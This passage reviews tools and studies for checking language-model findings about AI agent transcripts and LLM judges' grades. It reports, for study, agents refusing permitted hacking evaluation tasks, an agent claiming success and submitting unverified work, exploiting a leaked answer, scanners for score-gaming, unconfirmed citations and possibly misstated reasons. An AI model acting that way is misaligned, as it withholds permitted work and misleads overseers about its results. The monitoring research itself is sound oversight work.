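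Albu and colleagues showed the tool to a focus group of seven people, then surveyed 24 others, most of whom had two years of professional experience or less. Of the 24, 21 agreed at least slightly that grouping the prompts this way represents a developer's intent clearly. Some worried that companies could use the records to monitor their developers. Participants saw only a demonstration or screenshots, so it is unknown whether the conversations help reviewers find mistakes. Albu and colleagues suggest testing this by having developers review an agent's changes with and without the tool.

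## Findings about AI agents linked to passages of their transcripts

A *transcript* is the full record of an AI agent's run: its messages, the commands it ran and the results that came back. Researchers who test agents may have thousands of transcripts to read, while a developer who looks up the conversation behind a line of code has one log. Researchers need transcripts because a score shows only that an agent failed, not whether it lacked the skill, refused the task, or needed a program that was missing from the test environment.

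Most agent transcripts are too long to read in full. In *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026), 3,973 transcripts of agents trying to fix bugs in real software averaged 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters each. Reading one of average length would take 34 hours at six characters per word and 250 words per minute, though much of it is program output that people would skim. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single research project in which a team of agents generated 13 million tokens.

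A language model often reads the transcripts first and reports findings, such as "the agent refused the task in message 12", which a person then validates. The finding is the output segment, and message 12 is the source element. Validation still takes time. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,247 transcripts. If each transcript produced one finding that took two minutes to check, one person would need about 42 hours. Most people will check only a sample, so it matters what software can check for them.

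### Docent: from a question to cited passages

The research lab Transluce released Docent in March 2025 to speed up the analysis of agent transcripts (Meng, Huang and colleagues, *Introducing Docent*, 2025). In an early example, the researchers looked at problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve and asked, "did the agent ever do stuff that was completely irrelevant to the task?" Docent found ten cases in which the model got stuck and began to produce gibberish. *Introducing Docent* follows one of these findings to Block 11 of the transcript for task 83, where the model had stopped writing code and was discussing the task in abstract, pseudo-technical language.

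Since June 2026, Docent has organized such searches as "analysis plans", which Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents as a way to make the analysis verifiable. The documentation, Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, includes an example that works like this:

1. The user asks a question in plain language, such as what mistakes the agents made. A coding agent turns it into a short program, the plan.
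2. A database query selects 100 transcripts. This step doesn't use a language model.
3. A language model reads each transcript separately and summarizes any mistakes in a sentence or two. The plan can also require fixed answers, such as "match" or "no match", and an explanation that cites passages.
4. Another query collects the 100 summaries.
5. A language model reads all the summaries together and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

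The interface shows the prompt and results for each step and links to the transcripts, so users can see what the model was asked as well as what it answered. If a user wanted serious mistakes but the model was asked for "any mistakes", the results may be accurate without answering the user's question.

The links don't always lead directly to the evidence. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step can cite only the material it received. In this example, the last step received summaries, so a claim about a category can cite the summaries but not the passages behind them. A user who stops at the summary is checking one piece of generated text against another. If 95% of the summaries are right and the model categorizes 95% of them correctly, both steps will be right for only about 90% of the transcripts.

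Transluce also advises users not to ask a model to confirm a suspicion. A model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there is no real one. For example, if a user asks whether agent A spends less time reading files than agent B, the model can quote genuine passages in which A rushes into an edit and B carefully opens a file. Transluce recommends having the model rate each transcript separately, so that the user can compare the ratings.

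### Testing a finding by changing the evaluation

Researchers have confirmed some of Docent's findings by changing the agents' environment and seeing whether the results changed, which is a stronger test than reading the cited passage. In one evaluation, Docent helped the researchers notice that the agents lacked software packages they needed. According to *Introducing Docent*, fixing this raised the share of tasks solved from 68.6% to 78%. In another case, Claude had solved a task whose answer was in a file used to set up the test environment. When the researchers removed the answer from the file, Claude could no longer solve the task.

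This second test resembles ContextCite's deletions. Removing the answer from the file showed that Claude depended on that answer, whereas a citation could show only that the answer was in the file and perhaps that Claude had opened the file.

GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Transluce investigated with Docent and attributed the gap to time-outs, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. Anyone can check those two figures by counting the time-outs in the records. The explanation is harder to confirm, because some runs that timed out would have failed anyway. It is still plausible, since the whole gap would be explained if about a third of the extra time-outs had cut off runs that would have succeeded.

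### Inspect Scout: numbered messages and clickable references

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs, a software developer. It can analyze thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Its *scanners* are programs that search transcripts for a pattern. METR, an organization that tests advanced models, offers Scout for use on finished evaluations. The example in METR's *Running Scout Scans* includes scanners for broken test environments and for agents that game the scoring.

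Some scanners only look for keywords, while others use a language model. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the software numbers the messages before the model reads them, so the model can write [M12] in its explanation to refer to the twelfth message. A function described in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* matches each reference to the original message. In the results, the user can click a reference in the model's explanation to open the message.

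Dubois and colleagues demonstrate Scout on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks on which models had scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the failed runs, they found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases, but models also refused in other words. The researchers therefore had a language model give each transcript one of four labels:

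| Label | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Made a real attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | Refused at some point but made meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoided the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Kept refusing and never attempted the task |

In early trials, the scanner model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of labeling the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

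Requiring references may also make the findings more accurate. Dubois and colleagues say that scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and that requiring them to cite the relevant section makes this less common. This seems plausible, because a model has to find a refusal in the transcript before it can cite it. But their advice is based on experience, and they call for systematic research on such practices.

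Dubois and colleagues recommend measuring a scanner's accuracy by comparing its labels with those of people who, ideally, haven't seen its output. A user who opens a finding in Scout has already read the model's verdict, and the CSIRO experiment on extracted data suggests that this can make people accept wrong answers. Links help users investigate individual findings, but transcript labels from people who haven't seen the findings give a better estimate of how many are wrong.

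### A quote for every label

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links to individual phrases rather than whole messages. The tool labels phrases that show what an agent is doing, using a list of 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 more specific categories, and includes the agent's words with each label.

In one run, an agent tried to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. These are some of the labels from its last steps, slightly simplified:

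| Agent's words | Action | Specific category |
|---|---|---|
| "The changes ... have been successfully applied" | Reasoning | Conclude success from evidence |
| "it would be prudent to test that the changes have the desired effect" | Evaluating | Plan verification step |
| "since we cannot run a Django server ... we will proceed with submitting" | Evaluating | Recognize knowledge boundary |
| "Let's submit the changes" | Executing | Submit and end the run |

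Gao and colleagues call this pattern "submit anyway, without verifying", and the fix failed. The quotes let a reader see the problem in seconds, without reading all 16 turns of the run.

The researchers then checked whether this pattern, in which the agent recognizes that it can't verify something and submits anyway, was common in failed runs. It appeared in 4 of 16 sampled failures and 1 of 16 sampled successes. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test). The pattern clearly explains what happened in the Django run, but it is not yet a reliable sign of failure.

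To test the labels, Gao and colleagues compared the model with human coders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 78% of items and would agree on 15% by chance, kappa is (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.85 ≈ 0.74. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

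| Kappa | 10 actions | 46 subactions |
|---|---|---|
| Two human coders | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Model and main human coder | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The model came close to human agreement on subactions, but the two human coders labeled only 20 sentences, all from research papers that describe agents. Agreement may be lower on transcripts, because an agent's own notes can be messy and ambiguous, while papers are usually written to make its behavior clear. Gao and colleagues consider the checks good enough for comparing broad profiles of the agents they sampled, but say that using the detailed labels to diagnose failures needs further validation.

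### What software can check about a quote

A program can confirm without a language model that the cited message exists and contains the quoted words. It can also confirm who wrote them, which matters because the words "too dangerous" might come from a file the agent opened rather than from the agent itself. These checks take little enough computation to run on every finding, and they eliminate invented quotes.

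Two of the quotes in the table above contain an ellipsis, so a search for the exact text would fail. A program could search for the two halves separately, but the omitted words might change the meaning. If the agent had written "The changes to one of the two files have been successfully applied", both halves of the first quote would match, even though half of the work had not been done.

A genuine quote can also fail to support its label. The agent in the Django run wrote that it would be prudent to test the changes, and the tool labeled this action "evaluating". The more specific label, "plan verification step", is accurate, because the agent planned a test but never ran it. Someone who counts "evaluating" labels to see how thoroughly an agent checks its work would count this sentence in the agent's favor. A program can confirm that the agent wrote the sentence, but it takes judgment to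 decide whether the sentence supports the label.

The rest of the transcript can reverse what a quote seems to show. Suppose an agent on a hacking task writes in message 12 that the next step is too dangerous, then reconsiders and completes the task in message 40. A scanner that stops at the first refusal would report that the agent refused, and its link would take the reader to a real refusal in message 12. The right label is "partial refusal", but the reader would have to continue to message 40 to see why. Dubois and colleagues had their scanner read whole transcripts for this reason, even though stopping early would have been cheaper. The same problem can arise with AI scribes when a doctor suggests a treatment and then takes it back later in the visit.

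No check of the quotes can reveal what the model missed, because a missed refusal produces no finding and therefore no quote. To estimate the number of misses, someone has to read some of the transcripts that the scanner did *not* flag, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts for refusals, and 45 of those turn out to be right. A person then reads 100 of the other 950 and finds two refusals. That suggests about 19 misses in all:

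950 × 2/100 = 19

45 / (45 + 19) ≈ 70%

So the scanner found about 70% of the refusals, even though 90% of its findings were right and all of its quotes may have been genuine. If the person had found no refusals in those 100 transcripts, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one, which would mean 28 misses. The person would have to read many more transcripts to get a more precise estimate.

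### Transect: a timeline of the whole run

Pilditch and colleagues address omissions differently with Transect, a package built on Inspect Scout. Transect can label every step of a run instead of reporting only the steps that look interesting, so a rare behavior shows up as a low count.

In the example run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to develop a machine learning method and write a paper about it. The main agent produced 580 outputs and launched helper agents 79 times. Transect shows the run on a timeline with one position for each of the main agent's outputs. Some rows contain facts copied from the record, such as messages from the human operator, launches of helper agents, and the amount of text in the main agent's working memory. Other rows contain a language model's labels for what the agent was doing, such as debugging or writing up. The report also breaks down the number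 of tokens by activity. Reviewers can trace any label or event back to its place in the transcript.

A reviewer has little to validate in an operator message, which is on the timeline because the log contains it. Labels need more checking because they are judgments that may be wrong. To show how stable the labels are, Transect can have the model label each output five times. A gray strip then shows the share of the ten possible pairs of labels that differ. If four labels are "debugging" and one is "reflecting", four of the ten pairs differ, so the value is 0.4.

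For research activities, all five labels agreed on 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). The model is therefore fairly consistent, but it could make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, and they say that stability doesn't establish validity. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the labeling, so it was judging its own work, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favor their own outputs.

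The agent rarely seemed to form hypotheses. Only two outputs had that label, compared with 56 for "reflecting", and none had the label "analysis design". Coming up with solutions accounted for about 22,000 tokens, less than 0.2% of the total. The agent may have had few ideas, or the labeling may have missed them because each output gets only one main label. An output that proposes an idea and then writes code to test it, for example, may count only as engineering. Pilditch and colleagues therefore call a missing label weak evidence that the behavior was absent.

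This is harder to judge because helper agents generated 89% of the tokens, and Transect assigns a helper's tokens to whatever the main agent was doing when it launched the helper. If a helper had a new idea while revising the manuscript, the tokens for that idea would count as writing or reviewing.

Transect also labels the helpers by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. Helpers assigned to citations used about 5 million tokens, but when Pilditch and colleagues looked up the finished paper's 46 references in three databases, they could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 for a paper that people wrote on the same problem. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but a reviewer who followed a link from the label "citation" to the helper's instructions would not have learned that any references were unconfirmed.

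Readers can also infer causes from a timeline. In this run, a new phase of work began within ten steps of 28 of the 57 operator messages. Many messages would have had a new phase nearby by chance, because the run had 129 phases and a new one began every four or five outputs on average, but the pattern could look like the operator steering the agent. Pilditch and colleagues present these figures as co-occurrences, not effects.

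### A graph that links to each step

Docent, Inspect Scout, Transect, and Gao and colleagues' tool appear to have no published user studies. Two other tools have user studies, but neither study measured how often users opened the linked passages or how many wrong findings they rejected.

Graphectory Viewer, released in August 2026, draws an agent's run as a graph, with actions as nodes and arrows showing their order. Repeated runs of the same command share a node, so loops in the agent's behavior are visible in the graph. Clicking a node opens the agent's reasoning, the command and its result, with a tab for each time the agent ran the command. The average graph has only 35 nodes for 3 million characters of transcript. Trailblazer also draws the path an agent took, but to explain an answer about code.

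Colors show whether the agent was looking for the bug, changing the code or checking the change. Fixed rules assign these phases. For example, running a test before any edit can count as looking for the bug, while running it after an edit counts as checking the change. The rules give the same result every time, unlike a model's labels. But because they depend on the order of events, a test unrelated to the edited code could still appear as a check, and the user would have to open the node to notice.

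Jyu and colleagues asked five people to search sets of 25 transcripts, first with a text viewer and then with the graphs. They had ten minutes per viewer to find transcripts with these five features:

- a command that the agent repeated at least 20 times
- a line of thought that continued over consecutive steps
- at least two loops, each repeating a command at least three times
- a thought longer than 700 characters
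- a result longer than 20,000 characters

People found 2 of 25 correct answers (8%) with the text viewer and 21 (84%) with the graphs. Three of the five people finished all the tasks with the graphs, in five to eight minutes, and nobody finished them all with the text viewer.

Such a large gap is unlikely to be chance, but everyone used the graphs second, after practicing the same tasks. The tasks also suited the graphs, which show loops as loops and indicate the length of a thought by the size of an arrowhead. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Most of the answers also come from counting, and a short program could find a result longer than 20,000 characters. The study shows that people can locate a known feature faster in a graph, but it doesn't test whether they can tell if a claim about the agent is true.

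### Atlas: the directions an agent took and dropped

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for researchers who leave an agent to work on a question for hours and come back to many results. Researchers in the study received an average of 170 items per run, including papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings.

Atlas shows the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Clicking a node shows what the agent did, how that step was meant to serve the goal, and what it produced. Findings also link back to the turns they came from.

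In one scenario, an agent studies why AI systems fail on tasks that require reasoning across long texts. The researcher notices that the agent found few papers on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The tree shows that the agent ruled out this topic because the question was underspecified given the available literature. The researcher can disagree and reopen the topic. The tree can thus show directions the agent ruled out, which a final report might not mention, but it can't show directions that never occurred to the agent.

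The recorded reasons need some caution because they are also generated text. An agent may drop a topic for one reason and record another that sounds better, so the link from a dropped branch to its recorded reason shows the agent's justification, which may not be what caused the choice.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own questions, one with Atlas and one with a chat window and a document viewer. They had 20 minutes per run. The chat window contained the same information as Atlas about directions taken and dropped, but as running text.

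| Median rating | Atlas | Chat and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the agent decided and why | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of what it produced | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

All but one of the participants preferred Atlas overall, and everyone felt more confident about what to do next. Several said they could now see the options the agent had set aside. Those options were also in the chat window, so the way Atlas presented them probably made them easier to see.

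These are all self-ratings. The study didn't measure whether participants had understood the agent's decisions correctly or caught any mistakes. The Traceable Text study of medical summaries showed that confidence is a poor guide to either. Participants found the two interfaces similarly useful for some of the harder questions, such as whether findings contradicted each other. Two of them said that such decisions still depended on their own scientific judgment.

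Six participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them was deciding whether to report how well the coders in a study agreed. Atlas went through more than 100 papers and estimated that only about 15% reported this. The participant said the figures gave them more confidence, and decided against reporting it. Atlas can therefore influence a real decision, but the 15% is a model's estimate, and its accuracy depends on how well the model read those papers.

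Suh and colleagues' interviews before building Atlas suggest which errors would be hardest to catch. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result. In both cases the agent had chosen a reasonable direction, so the tree would probably have looked fine. A link from the finding to the experiment would take the researcher to the right code, but they would still have to read it to notice the error.

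## Automatic grades linked to the words they rest on

The labels on agent transcripts came from *LLM judges*, language models that grade or label other models' output. Developers also use LLM judges to grade ordinary responses. Someone building a chatbot for children might collect hundreds of sample answers and have a judge score how well each suits a young child. Here the output segment is the grade, and the source element is the wording the grade is based on. Before acting on the scores, the developer has to decide whether to trust them.

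*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) shows how little readers can learn from a score alone. GPT-4.1 rated the injuries of simulated disaster victims from 1 to 4. It gave a 4 to a girl who had no pulse and wasn't breathing. It also gave a 4 to a boy who was bleeding from the ears but had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians rated him 2. Readers can't tell from the scores whether the model overlooked the boy's pulse or gave too much weight to the bleeding.

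Most judges can explain a grade in a paragraph, but the developer then has to find the parts of the response that the explanation refers to. For 200 responses of 300 words, each with a 100-word explanation, the developer has to read 80,000 words, which takes more than five hours at 250 words per minute.

### How Evalet takes a grade apart

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EVALET*, present a system that grades pieces of a response instead of the whole. In one of their examples, a model explains T cells, a type of immune cell, to a young child. The words are simple, but the explanation is full of weapons. An ordinary judge gives it a middling score for age appropriateness. Evalet handles it like this:

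1. A language model reads the whole response and notes its observations. Without this step, it often overlooked things.
2. It copies out every fragment that matters for the criterion, such as the T cells "shooting their special microscopic guns".
3. It names the fragment's *function*, meaning what those words do as far as the criterion is concerned. Here the function is "war-related imagery". Under a different criterion, engagement, the same words get the label "personification".
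4. It rates each function as positive or negative and gives a reason.
5. The software calculates the score as the share of functions rated positive. With three positive functions and one negative, the response would score 75%.
6. The software turns the function labels from all responses into embeddings and plots them on a map, where similar functions form clusters. A fragment about cells that "move like giant armored tanks" lands near the guns, although the two share no important words.

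In the response itself, positive fragments are green and negative ones orange. Clicking a fragment opens its label and the judge's reason.

Many automatic judges produce a score and then cite words to justify it. Evalet calculates its score from the fragments, so they determine it, much as SymGen's placeholders determine the numbers on the screen. It is less certain why the model rated a fragment as negative, because its stated reason is generated text.

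The calculation also weights every fragment equally, so a story with one terrifying image and nine harmless fragments would score 90%. Judging fragments separately can lose context too. When someone asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, Evalet flagged several sentences of the answer as harmful.

The map can expose mistakes that are hard to see in a single response. In an invented example about advertisements, the judge rates the metaphor in "Illuminate your next chapter" positively but marks down "Calm is just a drop away!" for lack of novelty. Seen together, these ratings suggest that the judge has no clear standard for wordplay. Kim and colleagues also ran Evalet on 210 reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. The judge gave credit for self-reflection when the model asked a question and immediately answered it, which may be only a habit of style.

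The researchers tested how well Evalet finds the right fragments, using 402 passages in which people had marked errors. Evalet found 90% of the sentences that most annotators had marked, while a judge that scored first and picked fragments afterwards found 84%. About 61% of the sentences Evalet picked were ones the annotators had marked, and the figure for the other judge was similar. Every passage had at least three errors that annotators agreed on, and Evalet was given the broad types of error to look for. In text with fewer errors, a larger share of its picks would probably be false alarms.

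### Ten developers look for wrong judgments

Kim and colleagues recruited ten people who had worked on projects with language models. Each used Evalet for one set of 100 responses and a simpler version for another. GPT-4o mini had written short horror stories for one set and advertisements for the other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already judged them. Participants had 15 minutes per set to list problems in the responses and in Claude's evaluations.

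The simpler version also highlighted the relevant fragments and had a map, but it merged the reasons into one paragraph per response. The study therefore tests whether giving each fragment its own label, rating and reason helps, not whether highlighting itself does.

| Average | Evalet | One paragraph per response | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the judge's evaluations | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
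| Problems found in the responses | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Times a participant opened a full response | 20.9 | 33.9 | under 0.001 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the responses' problems (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 0.04 |

Participants found 48% more problems with the judge when they used Evalet. Because the study had ten people, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two problems per person. Participants listed fewer problems in the responses, though that may have been chance, so the totals were nearly equal (6.1 and 5.9). Evalet seems to have shifted people's attention from the responses to the judge, which is useful for someone deciding whether to trust the scores.

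In these counts, a problem was anything in the evaluations that a participant disagreed with or found inconsistent. There was no answer key, so it's unknown how many wrong judgments the participants missed, or how many of their objections were mistaken.

One participant said that Evalet didn't increase trust but made it "easier to verify my trust". With the paragraphs, participants tended toward extremes. One ignored the judge's reasons entirely, while another moved on whenever a response scored 100% and its one-line summary seemed sensible. Seven of the ten used the scores to choose which responses to open, often those at 0% or 100%, so a wrong score in the middle would go unexamined.

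Participants then had ten minutes to correct two known faults in the judge by giving it examples to follow. For the advertisements, the corrections worked on 77% of test cases with Evalet and 73% with the simpler version. For the horror stories, they worked on only 25% with Evalet and 38% with the simpler version. These figures are rough because only five people used each version on each kind of text. Evalet may have done worse on the stories because its fragments, though small enough to check, were sometimes too long to be precise examples. Some ran to several sentences, and users had to submit the whole fragment even if they objected to one phrase. The simpler version let them select the exact words.

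Attune, built by Chopra and colleagues, lets users change the scoring rules directly. It compares patients in pairs, assigns scores, and then works out criteria and rules that fit those scores. A clinician can read and edit the rule for a group of patients, then have the software rescore everyone. The initial rules summarize a pattern in the scores and may not be what produced them, but an edited rule does constrain the new scores. Eight specialists who tried Attune quickly came to trust its criteria, but that trust is justified only if the criteria were right.

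### Highlighted verdicts in a chat

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) grades a chatbot's responses during the conversation. A user who asks for a friendlier tone in one message and more statistics in another can lose track of which requests the chatbot has followed. OnGoal uses GPT-4o to list the user's goals, merge those that overlap, and judge whether each new response *confirms*, *contradicts* or *ignores* each goal. The user can click a verdict to read an explanation and see the words it is based on, copied from the response and highlighted in green, red or yellow.

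Twenty people, most of them students, used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses. One boss wanted conversational language and the other wanted formal, technical language, and the bosses also disagreed on two other points. Half the participants used OnGoal, and half used the same chatbot and list of goals without the verdicts. After each chatbot response, participants judged whether it met a goal chosen at random.

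OnGoal's users reported lower mental demand than those without it (2.7 against 3.9 out of 5). They spent a little less time reading and a little more checking, so the average times for reading, evaluating and reviewing add up to about 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without, although the abstract says its users spent less time.

They were also more likely to feel that the chatbot had met their goals. But by OnGoal's own count, the average number of confirmed goals was about the same, at 3.7 with the verdicts on screen and 3.8 without. The verdicts apparently changed people's opinions more than they changed the articles. Some participants switched from "no" to "yes" after seeing highlighted evidence, and Coscia and colleagues treat this as a sign of shared understanding. It may be, if the highlights pointed to something the participants had missed, but it could also be overreliance. The researchers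 didn't test the verdicts against expert judgments, and users rated the verdicts' accuracy at only 2.9 out of 5.

Some of the trouble comes from highlighting particular words as evidence for a quality of the whole text. An interface can highlight a few casual phrases as evidence of conversational language in an article that is mostly stiff. A grade of "ignored" is even harder to support with highlights, since there may be no words that show something is missing. One participant noticed that OnGoal used some of the same evidence to grade a goal as satisfied and as ignored.

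### How often people catch a wrong grade

To measure how often people catch wrong grades, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an automatic judge's scores. The judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives written reasons. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the judge's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed 34 of the judge's scores by at least two points. They excluded eight of these changes from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or the error couldn't be checked from the video alone, leaving 26 planted errors.

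The experts tended to agree less with the planted errors than with the correct scores, but not reliably. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.77, meaning that if one planted error and one correct score were picked at random, the experts would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conditions were favorable, because the experts had already formed their own opinions and had been warned that the judge could be wrong. The AUC doesn't measure the share of planted errors the experts would catch, which depends on how much disagreement counts as rejecting a score.

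When most of the judge's grades are correct, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more mistaken objections than valid ones. A developer who changed the judge after every objection could therefore make it worse.

Dong and colleagues also report that the judge's comments made the experts more accurate on unaltered scores, reducing their average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the same comments, so experts who moved toward the judge's view could be counted as more accurate even where the judge was wrong.

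No study appears to have measured how often people catch wrong grades that are linked to highlighted words. The nearest evidence is in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an automatic judge that searches the web, selects quotes and decides whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. They kept the judge's verdict when its confidence was above 62%. People decided the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences, on which the judge was right only 60.5% of the time.

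The researchers tried ten ways of helping people with these sentences. The best was to show the search results and selected quotes but hide the judge's verdict and reasoning. This made people more accurate when the judge was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the judge's labels, explanations and confidence led people to rely on it too much, as model-written reasons did in the CSIRO experiment on extracted data. Across all 1,918 sentences, combining the judge with people who saw only the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the judge alone. Once people had more practice, though, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

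Evalet and OnGoal color their highlights by verdict, so users see the judge's verdict before they have read the words. Either system could show the fragments in a neutral color first and reveal the rating once the user has decided. Jain and colleagues' results make this worth trying, although they tested facts that people could look up, and a judgment about a horror story's atmosphere can't be checked that way.

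### Many responses side by side, with no judge

*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier approach that doesn't use an automatic judge. The interface shows dozens of complete responses on one page and highlights what they have in common or where they differ. The researchers had interviewed eight people who worked with language models, and all of them read outputs by hand because automatic scores hadn't predicted what worked for their purposes. They often didn't know in advance which differences would matter, and a summary or search could have hidden those differences, so the researchers kept all the text on the screen.

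The software finds patterns by comparing words:

- *Exact matches* are the longest strings of at least three words that occur in more than one response. Each gets its own color, up to a maximum of 12.
- *Unique words* are the five words in each response that are most distinctive, meaning frequent there but rare in the others.
- *Positional diction clustering* groups sentences that use similar words at a similar point in different responses, such as the opening lines of several stories.

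For the clustering, the similarity of two sentences X and Y is:

(words of X that occur in Y + words of Y that occur in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

"You should take it with food" has six words, and "You should not take it with food" has the same six plus "not". Of the 13 words in total, 12 also appear in the other sentence, so the score is 12/13 ≈ 0.92. If the sentences come at about the same point in two responses, the software will probably group them, even though they give opposite advice.

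Users can see the groups in two ways. A grid shows full responses, with each group's sentences in the same color. An interleaved view stacks each group's sentences and grays out a word if the sentence above has the same word in the same position. The "not" would stay black in this view. In the grid, both sentences would share a color, and one participant reported not fully reading sentences highlighted as similar to earlier ones.

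Twenty-four graduate students compared this interface with a plain list. When they had to pick and edit one of nine drafts of an email, the interface made no measurable difference, since nine emails are few enough to read without help. When they looked for differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, they wrote down significantly more with the highlights and spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes against 8.8). This count doesn't show how many of the differences were real.

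In eight case studies, people brought their own tasks and viewed up to 100 responses at once. They used the views for different things:

| View | What people could do | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | See how repetitive a model was, and spot outliers in the unmarked text | Most matches were stock phrases |
| Unique words | Skim business ideas for their subject | The words didn't convey a legal argument |
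| Grid with groups | See whether a model gave a character a distinct voice | Poems varied too much for anything to match |
| Interleaved groups | Choose the best version of each sentence | A user studying trademarks needed the surrounding text |

One participant was writing a prompt for a web application and found that the prompt failed once in 50 responses. She hadn't planned to look at that many until the researchers suggested it.

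### Fragments or full text

Showing the full text gives users a chance to catch problems that the AI judge misses. If Evalet's model fails to detect that a children's story is frightening, the story gets no orange highlight and no mark on the map, so a user who works from the map has no reason to open it. In the grid, the user can still see the frightening sentence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a second map for text that the judge didn't assess. Their participants also complained of losing the "bigger picture", such as whether a story held together, which no single fragment shows.

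The drawback is that reading a hundred 100-word responses in full takes about 40 minutes, and Gero and colleagues rarely saw anyone want more than 100 at once. Fragments should work for larger sets, because a user can check a cluster without reading every response in it. This is still mostly unproven, since the Evalet study also used 100 responses per set, and the researchers warn that the map gets harder to navigate as fragments accumulate.

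The number of responses reviewed matters most when failures are rare. If a chatbot goes wrong once in 50 responses, someone who reads 20 has a 33% chance of seeing a failure, and someone who reads 100 has an 87% chance. If it goes wrong once in 1,000, reading 100 gives only about a 10% chance. A judge can go through all 1,000, but it will flag the failure only if the criterion covers it and the model detects it. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with fragments to find out what the criterion should include, then correcting the judge, and then going back to whole responses. A developer who picks some of those responses at random instead of by score can also find failures that the judge missed.
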